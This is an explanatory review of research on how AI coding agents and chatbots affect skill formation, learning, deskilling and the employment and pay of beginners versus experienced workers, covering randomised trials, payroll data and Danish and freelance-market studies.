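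The evidence conflicts on whether experienced developers gain more from AI than beginners. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains in commits among less active developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that a 2026 paper in *Science* by Simone Daniotti and colleagues found larger gains among experienced developers than beginners. Both could be right, because a developer with twenty years' experience may work mostly in a company's private code and look inactive on GitHub. The studies also measured different things, and an increase in commits may matter little if few of the changes reach users.

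A recent randomised trial outside software found a similar gap between starting work and finishing it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes giving two months of access to Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Research papers often take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

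The same study followed researchers who had adopted agents on their own. They produced more research than those who had not, and an AI grader scored their work higher. This comparison cannot show that agents caused the difference, because early adopters may be more productive anyway. METR had the opposite problem, because the keenest AI users did not take part.

### People who cannot program

The obsolescence claim is about people who can't program, but all the developers in these trials already could. Many non-programmers now practise "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in February 2025. In the strict sense of the term, the user describes a program in ordinary language, tries what the AI produces and asks for changes, without ever reading the code.

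Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications with an AI agent. The students tried out a sample application, told the agent what to build, tested the result and asked for improvements. They never saw the code, and a person graded the finished applications.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues found that students who did better on a computer science test also built better applications, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation for writing skill was 0.29. Computer science scores still predicted success after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. Knowing how programs work evidently helps even people who cannot see the code, perhaps because they think to specify what should happen when a user clicks twice. But computer science skill explains only about 15 per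 cent of the variation in the students' results, and writing skill about 8 per cent. The students were also all in higher education, and the tasks were small.

The survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) also found greater access without matching competence. Non-developers and novices were more likely than professionals to agree that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise. But non-developers were also the most likely to report that checking the result broke down or confused them. According to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), professionals do not vibe code even when they use agents.

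Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found better results for people working outside their field. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs at least partly succeeded 89 per cent of the time and everyone else 88 per cent. But when a session ran into trouble, novices at the task gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. The people who chose to use Claude Code for work outside their field were probably more confident and technical than their colleagues, so the figures may overstate how well an average accountant, for example, would do.

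Random assignment removes that problem. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 573 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave some of the consultants access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science, which was outside their skills. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks alone. Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group on three tasks but did not match the firm's data scientists. AI helped them, unlike the novices in the biology laboratory, but an employer who needed expert work would still have had a reason to hire an expert.

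*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held over one day in August 2026 at an Indian IT company. The researchers randomised 6,806 employees. About 2,550 were non-coders from departments such as sales and marketing, who all got AI, though half of them got a weaker version. Some of the company's developers and senior experts had to work without AI. Everyone attempted the same 14 programming tasks in an application whose code had never appeared online.

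The trial also tests whether understanding the customer remains a separate skill. Participants received an exact specification for half the day, and for the other half a transcript in which a colleague with no technical background described what she needed. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the transcript. The trial registry lists no results yet, but if non-coders with the stronger AI matched developers without AI, that would be the most direct evidence so far for the obsolescence claim.

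Two features of the design will complicate the answer. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved from the specification on its first attempt, and those are the tasks on which a non-coder would do best. On the other hand, the system told participants how many hidden tests their program had passed and let them try again. A shopkeeper building her own stock system would not get this feedback.

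### Learning with AI and learning from a video

Someone who follows a how-to video gets some practice. AI can teach like a video, but it can also do the job for the user, who then gets no practice.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found that students who learned with ChatGPT did better on an exam, on average, than students who learned without a language model. Before the exam, they asked 179 students to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, YouTube and other students.

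The gains depended on how well students could question the chatbot and check its answers, not on their grades or what they already knew. Students who were poor at this gained little or did worse. The finding is weakened because the students were learning about language models, and someone who is good at using them may also find it easier to learn about them.

These students were trying to learn, but people at work usually want to finish the task. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied learning during work tasks in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 software engineers a task that required an unfamiliar Python library. Some had an AI assistant and the others wrote the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had used.

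PPC Land reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. In return, the engineers with AI finished only slightly sooner, and Scientific American notes that the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. The quiz also came straight after a single short task, so it does not measure what either group would know after a year with the library.

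In a second experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses, then tested them on their own code. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the rest had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished sooner and produced more accurate code, but understood it much less well. With the agent, weaker students produced code as accurate as stronger students did, though the stronger students still understood theirs better.

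All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. After adjusting for that head start, Balepur and colleagues found that these students did worse. Outside the experiment, they would have used the agent again, so a poor understanding hurts them only when the agent fails or somebody has to judge its work. Those situations will become rarer as agents improve.

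The consultants in the data science trial did not learn much either. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that using ChatGPT helped them answer technical questions later without it. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is worn.

Experts may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

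Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chuma and colleagues mention this result and Shen and Tamkin's as examples of skilled work that no longer builds skill in the person doing it.

An important difference between the two cases is that the engineers failed to acquire a skill, while the doctors seem to have lost one. The Polish evidence is also weaker, since nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and the adjustments Budzyń and colleagues made could not account for every difference. Three months is a surprisingly short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. Perhaps the doctors had only become less attentive without the AI's prompts,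 which might be easier to reverse.

The effect, if real, is one that how-to videos never had on electricians, because the videos did not reduce the amount of wiring electricians had to do.

### From tasks to occupations

A trial can show that AI helps beginners but provide little evidence about whether they will be better off. Suppose a novice handles ten cases a day and an expert handles fifteen. AI raises the novice's output by 34 per cent, as in the customer-support study, and does nothing for the expert. The expert's lead shrinks from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. An employer might then pay novices more or refuse to pay extra for experience. If there is only so much work, the employer might also hire fewer people. These responses can't occur within the trial because it keeps the same people in the same jobs at the same pay.

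A trial with existing employees also cannot detect the beginners a firm decides not to hire, or measure how a lost year of practice affects the supply of experts ten years later. The AI models in an experiment that long would be obsolete before it ended, and METR's first trial was out of date within a year.

Most trials also leave out a comparison with AI working alone, which matters most for the obsolescence claim. If a novice with AI matches an expert with AI, the novice may be contributing useful judgment, which gives the expert a new competitor, or the AI may be doing everything, in which case neither person is needed. The Indian trial's results should help distinguish these possibilities, because its researchers also had the same models attempt every task alone.

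## Jobs and wages since generative AI arrived

Employment and pay records cover people the experiments miss, such as graduates no firm hired. But the records also reflect other changes since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, including high interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. There is good evidence that young people now find it harder to start work in exposed occupations, meaning those in which AI can do or speed up many of the tasks. Researchers still disagree about how much of this difficulty is due to AI.

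### Software developers

If AI has changed employment anywhere, software is a likely place. Computing and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 per cent of the American workforce but accounted for more than a third of queries in Anthropic's first figures on how people used Claude. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to track coders, meaning developers, programmers, database administrators and others whose jobs need a lot of programming.

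The number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 per cent a year from then until early 2026. In industries where at least a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from about 6 per cent a year to roughly zero. This is compatible with Bessen's finding that developer employment is at record levels, because even slow growth leads to new records.

Factors other than AI could explain the slowdown. Software companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when postings for developers on the job site Indeed reached more than twice their pre-pandemic level. Those postings were already falling when ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and in the same year a US tax rule stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites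 two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to decline after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT's release.

About a third of coders work in a single industry, computer systems design, so a slump there could look like a slump in coding. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff as it grew or shrank. Suppose half of all coders work in banking, which grows by 1 per cent in a year, and half in software, which grows by 3 per cent. The number of coders should then grow by 2 per cent. If it grows by only 0.5 per cent, employers must have reduced the proportion of coders on their staff.

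After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. After three years at that pace, there are nearly 9 per cent fewer coders than there would otherwise have been.

Higher interest rates usually slow hiring across an industry, so the adjustment should remove most of their effect. It removes less of the effect of the hiring boom, because a firm that had hired too many developers would later cut back on developers more than on accountants. It also removes less of the tax rule's effect, because the rule made developers more expensive relative to sales staff. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025, yet coder employment in the most coding-intensive industries was still flat in early 2026. AI is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of the end of the boom.

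TPRI attributes the remaining growth to elastic demand, including demand for cheaper software and for better or entirely new products. Crane and Soto think this effect is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop those products.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The household survey is too small to show reliably what happened to each age group within an occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. Payrolls are also more reliable than job postings, since AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

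Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their main figure comes from dividing one result by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

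Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment rose by 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall, so there was no general loss of jobs.

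The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Base pay barely diverged, though the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Among software developers, pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest than for older colleagues for a time, but that may only mean that firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

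Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed Claude whole tasks, but not in those where they mostly worked through tasks with it. In the latter occupations, employment of workers over 40 tended to grow slightly faster.

They then scored occupations on codified knowledge, mainly by the education a job requires, and on tacit knowledge, mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Beginners' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. After they adjusted for the proportion of graduates in each occupation, only the result for tacit knowledge remained statistically significant.

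### Objections to the payroll study

Critics have suggested that interest rates explain the pattern. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that rates affect employment overall but do not account well for the disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring. They argued that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When they adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

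Excluding either technology firms or computer occupations changes the results little. The tax rule and over-hiring in the technology industry therefore cannot explain the general pattern, though they may have contributed to the decline among developers. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the pattern in data from professional networking profiles and job postings.

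Employment in exposed occupations also changed unusually during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen about 30. Some of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, but the gap had already returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, so the reversal doesn't explain the later fall of 17 or 18 points.

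Education is harder to account for because the payroll data don't show whether adjusting for it is right. Adjusting for the proportion of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap, from 18 to 9 points. If the pandemic separately harmed graduates' skills or their job market, the smaller figure is better. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

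The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while the Census Bureau's large annual survey shows about 2, which is not statistically different from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample over-represents large firms, so some of the beginners missing from its data may have found work at small ones. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole economy, but the evidence of a gap in private-sector office work is stronger.

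### Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked whether people who use AI chatbots have fared differently from similar people who do not. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, law, accountancy and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

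Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than non-users, and other users about 4 per cent more. But those differences already existed before ChatGPT. The test was therefore

effect = (change in users' earnings) − (change in non-users' earnings)

The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out anything above 2 per cent in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who believed they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable gains, and no occupation showed a significant effect.

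An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 per cent. Even if employers had passed the whole saving on to workers, pay would have risen by only about 3 per cent. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work detecting homework that pupils had written with one.

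Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work. The study found no such effect in teaching or accountancy, which require years of prior education. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This fits Autor's hope that AI will let people into better-paid work, but it does not show that AI caused the faster growth, because people often change occupation to earn more.

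The number of early-career workers also fell in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI use at these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of that.

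### Whether the two studies conflict

| | American payroll study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones | Users and workplaces that encourage chatbots with others in the same occupation |
| Pay | Base pay barely diverged | No effect above 2% |
| Young workers | Employment 19% below that of less exposed peers | Decline in several occupations, no larger where employers encouraged chatbots |

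Both studies find little change in pay and a decline in early-career work, although people often cite the studies against each other. Their findings differ on whether employers' use of AI caused the decline.

The Danish comparison would miss any effect that reached all workplaces at once. If a law firm without chatbots stopped hiring trainees because it expected to need fewer of them, the comparison would show no difference between it and a firm that stopped because it was using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that 99.5 per cent of non-users reported no effect on their earnings, and that the eleven occupations still accounted for their usual fifth of all Danish hours and earnings. However, the survey went to people who had jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates whom nobody hired.

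The American comparison has the opposite weakness, because it captures anything that harmed exposed occupations after 2022, not only AI. The study of firms that adopted AI coding tools provides more direct evidence, and it found that those firms hired far fewer junior engineers. This contradicts the Danish result for software, perhaps because coding tools replace more of a junior's work than a general chatbot does, or because American firms reacted faster.

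The Danish study is strong evidence that, by the end of 2024, chatbots had not changed the pay of people who already had jobs. Agents became capable of long tasks only later, while the American gap was still widening, so the study is weak evidence about their effects. The payroll study shows convincingly that young people's prospects worsened in occupations exposed to AI, but its evidence that AI was the main reason is less convincing.

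### Freelance work

Employers adjust slowly, but clients on freelance sites buy one piece of work at a time and can stop at any moment, so the effects of generative AI appeared there within months. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large freelance platform after ChatGPT's release and found that freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, received about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers with excellent records lost at least as much as the others.

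In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below its expected trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Novices generally did worse even in fields where AI complemented freelancers' skills.

Freelancers probably suffered sooner than employees because they sell their work by the task. A company that uses AI to write its product descriptions may still need its marketing assistant to deal with printers and attend meetings, but it has no such reason to keep paying a freelancer who wrote only the descriptions. The freelancer's client also buys a finished result, and AI is least like a how-to video when it produces that result itself.

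Both studies predate AI agents that can complete two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so they are more likely to understate the present effect than to overstate it. They also cover only one kind of market, and some of the human work lost there may have moved elsewhere. For example, a client who stopped hiring a translator online may have given the work to an employee with a chatbot.

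### The price of schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tested the distinction between codified and practice-based knowledge more directly. If AI makes codified knowledge, such as facts and procedures, easy to obtain, employers should pay less for an extra year of schooling. They may also pay more for experience if judgment becomes more useful as a result.

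In their model, a worker's pay is proportional to

F(*E* + *M*, *T*)

where *E* is her codified knowledge, which comes mainly from schooling, *M* is the codified knowledge that a machine supplies, and *T* is what she has learned through practice. *F* turns these into output. Because *E* and *M* are simply added together, a fact is equally useful whether the worker or the machine supplies it. The percentage by which another year of schooling raises her pay is then

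λ × θ × *E* ÷ (*E* + *M*)

Here λ is how much an extra year at school adds to a worker's codified knowledge, and θ is the weight of codified knowledge in output. Suppose λ is 10 per cent and θ is three-quarters. Without a machine, the extra year raises her pay by 7.5 per cent. If a machine then supplies codified knowledge equal to 8 per cent of her own and θ stays the same, the year raises her pay by only 6.9 per cent. She may well be more productive than before, but the extra year gives her a smaller pay advantage over a colleague without it.

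If codified and practice-based knowledge are poor substitutes for each other, plentiful codified knowledge makes practice more valuable. Beginners gain most from this because they learn fastest. But people also learn some routines at work that are tied to older technology, and these lose value when the technology changes. In the model, the return to a year of experience can therefore rise early in a career and fall later.

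Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this on about 656,000 wage records from the American household survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as developers, lawyers and financial managers, with the quarter in the least exposed, such as lorry drivers, waiters and construction labourers. The exposure index dates from 2021, so nobody could have fitted it to what happened after ChatGPT. They measured how the return to a year of schooling or experience changed in the most exposed occupations, and subtracted the change in the least exposed.

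| One more year of | Change in its return in exposed occupations, in log points |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | No clear change |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

In occupations exposed to AI, the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points (a log point is roughly 1 per cent of pay). In other occupations it stayed at 1.7. The return to experience rose for people with less than about 18 years of experience and fell for people with more.

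These figures measure how much another year of experience adds to pay. A steeper rise at the start of a career therefore favours people with a few years' experience over people with none, although Levy Yeyati and colleagues write that the pattern favours early-career workers. They estimate that graduates with 15 years' experience in exposed occupations earned about 3 per cent less than they would have if pay there had followed the pattern in other occupations. The same estimates imply that graduates with no experience lost more, nearly 6 per cent, while those with 25 years' experience lost about 3.5 per cent.

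The Danish study would not detect such losses if they affected users and non-users in an occupation equally. The losses are harder to reconcile with the payroll study, which found little difference in pay between more and less exposed occupations, though it measured only base pay.

### How firm the results are

The return to schooling showed no unusual trend before November 2022, and a placebo test that sets AI's arrival in January 2020 shows no effect. The results also hold when computing occupations are excluded, and when earlier returns to schooling and experience are allowed to differ by occupation.

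The survey conceals the exact earnings of the best-paid workers, which affects 11.5 per cent of records in exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in the others. In April 2023 the Census Bureau changed how it conceals them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat each concealed wage as at least a certain amount. If they use the Bureau's substitute figures instead, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09. They reasonably object that the substitutes give top earners the same wage whatever their schooling, and applying the old limit throughout gives a fall of 0.53. Even so, the schooling result depends heavily on how one treats the concealed wages.

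The results also depend on which occupations are compared. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared two groups with low exposure, they found a similar fall in the return to schooling, though that fall began before ChatGPT's release. With a different exposure index, the fall in the return to schooling remained, but the early-career rise in the return to experience was much weaker. The late-career decline is also uncertain, because signs of it appear before 2022 and more flexible estimates place its start later.

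### Whether years of experience measure tacit knowledge

The survey does not record how long people have done their jobs, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate experience as age minus years of schooling minus six. A 40-year-old who became a programmer after teaching for fifteen years therefore counts as an experienced programmer, as does a 40-year-old programmer who spent ten years at home with children.

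Even a perfect count of years at work would measure more than tacit knowledge. An experienced tax adviser also knows more written rules than a beginner, has more clients and can show a record of reliable work. Schooling also teaches some tacit knowledge, since medical students examine patients and chemistry students learn to handle equipment. A degree may raise pay partly by showing employers that someone is able and persistent. If AI gave employers another way to judge applicants, the return to schooling could fall even if education remained just as useful.

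There is another reason to doubt that the pay premium for experience measures tacit knowledge. Before ChatGPT, workers in exposed occupations with 25 years' experience earned about 27 log points more than those with five years' experience. In other occupations, the gap was about 12 log points. If the premium measured tacit knowledge, lawyers and developers would seem to rely on it far more than lorry drivers and construction labourers. That is possible, but people who say that tacit knowledge protects manual trades usually assume the reverse. The premium may instead be larger in exposed occupations because office careers offer more promotions.

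The explanation for the late-career decline is also uncertain. In the model, the decline comes from outdated routines, but the return to experience would fall in the same way if AI had learned some of what veterans know from practice, as the customer-support assistant appears to have done. The exposure measures do little to distinguish between these explanations. Language models are the obvious source of codified knowledge, yet exposure to them reproduces more of the change in the return to experience, while exposure to image generators produces the larger fall in the return to schooling.

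The study therefore provides moderately good evidence that AI has changed what employers pay for, and weaker evidence that the change depends on whether knowledge is codified or tacit. For now, the results are consistent with the view that judgment gained through practice becomes more valuable when information is easy to get. They are not encouraging for beginners, who have the least of that judgment.

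### The supply of future experts

Experienced workers can gain while entry-level jobs disappear, because they can give AI agents the simple tasks they used to give juniors. This can happen without layoffs if firms hire fewer graduates, as the payroll records suggest they have.

The same change makes training more expensive. Suppose a firm pays a junior $90,000 a year for work worth $80,000. Training her costs the firm $10,000 a year, which it recovers if she becomes a good senior and stays. If an agent can do the same work for $20,000, her work is worth only $20,000 to the firm, and training her costs $70,000. A competitor that hires her afterwards gets the benefit without having paid for it. Much lower starting salaries could make training worthwhile again, just as apprentice electricians accept lower pay while they learn. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between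 exposure to AI and young recruits' starting pay.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their theory, people become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of people who can check AI output. Meanwhile, the need for them grows because there is more output to check.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. If an occupation recruits 100 beginners a year, and each takes ten years to become an expert and then works for another thirty, it has 3,000 experts. If recruitment then falls by a fifth, the number of experts stays at 3,000 for ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the fall. Five years after that there are 2,900, and the number eventually settles at 2,400. Higher pay for experts would attract new recruits, but they would need ten years of practice to become experts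 themselves.

ChatGPT was released less than four years ago, too recently for employment data to show such a shortage. The shortage might never matter if AI can do the experts' work by the time they retire. Catalini and colleagues also expect simulated practice with AI to help people master a skill faster, and the Danish chatbot users who moved into IT support may have found another way into that field. The risk is greatest if AI becomes good enough to replace beginners but then remains, for decades, too unreliable to work without experts.
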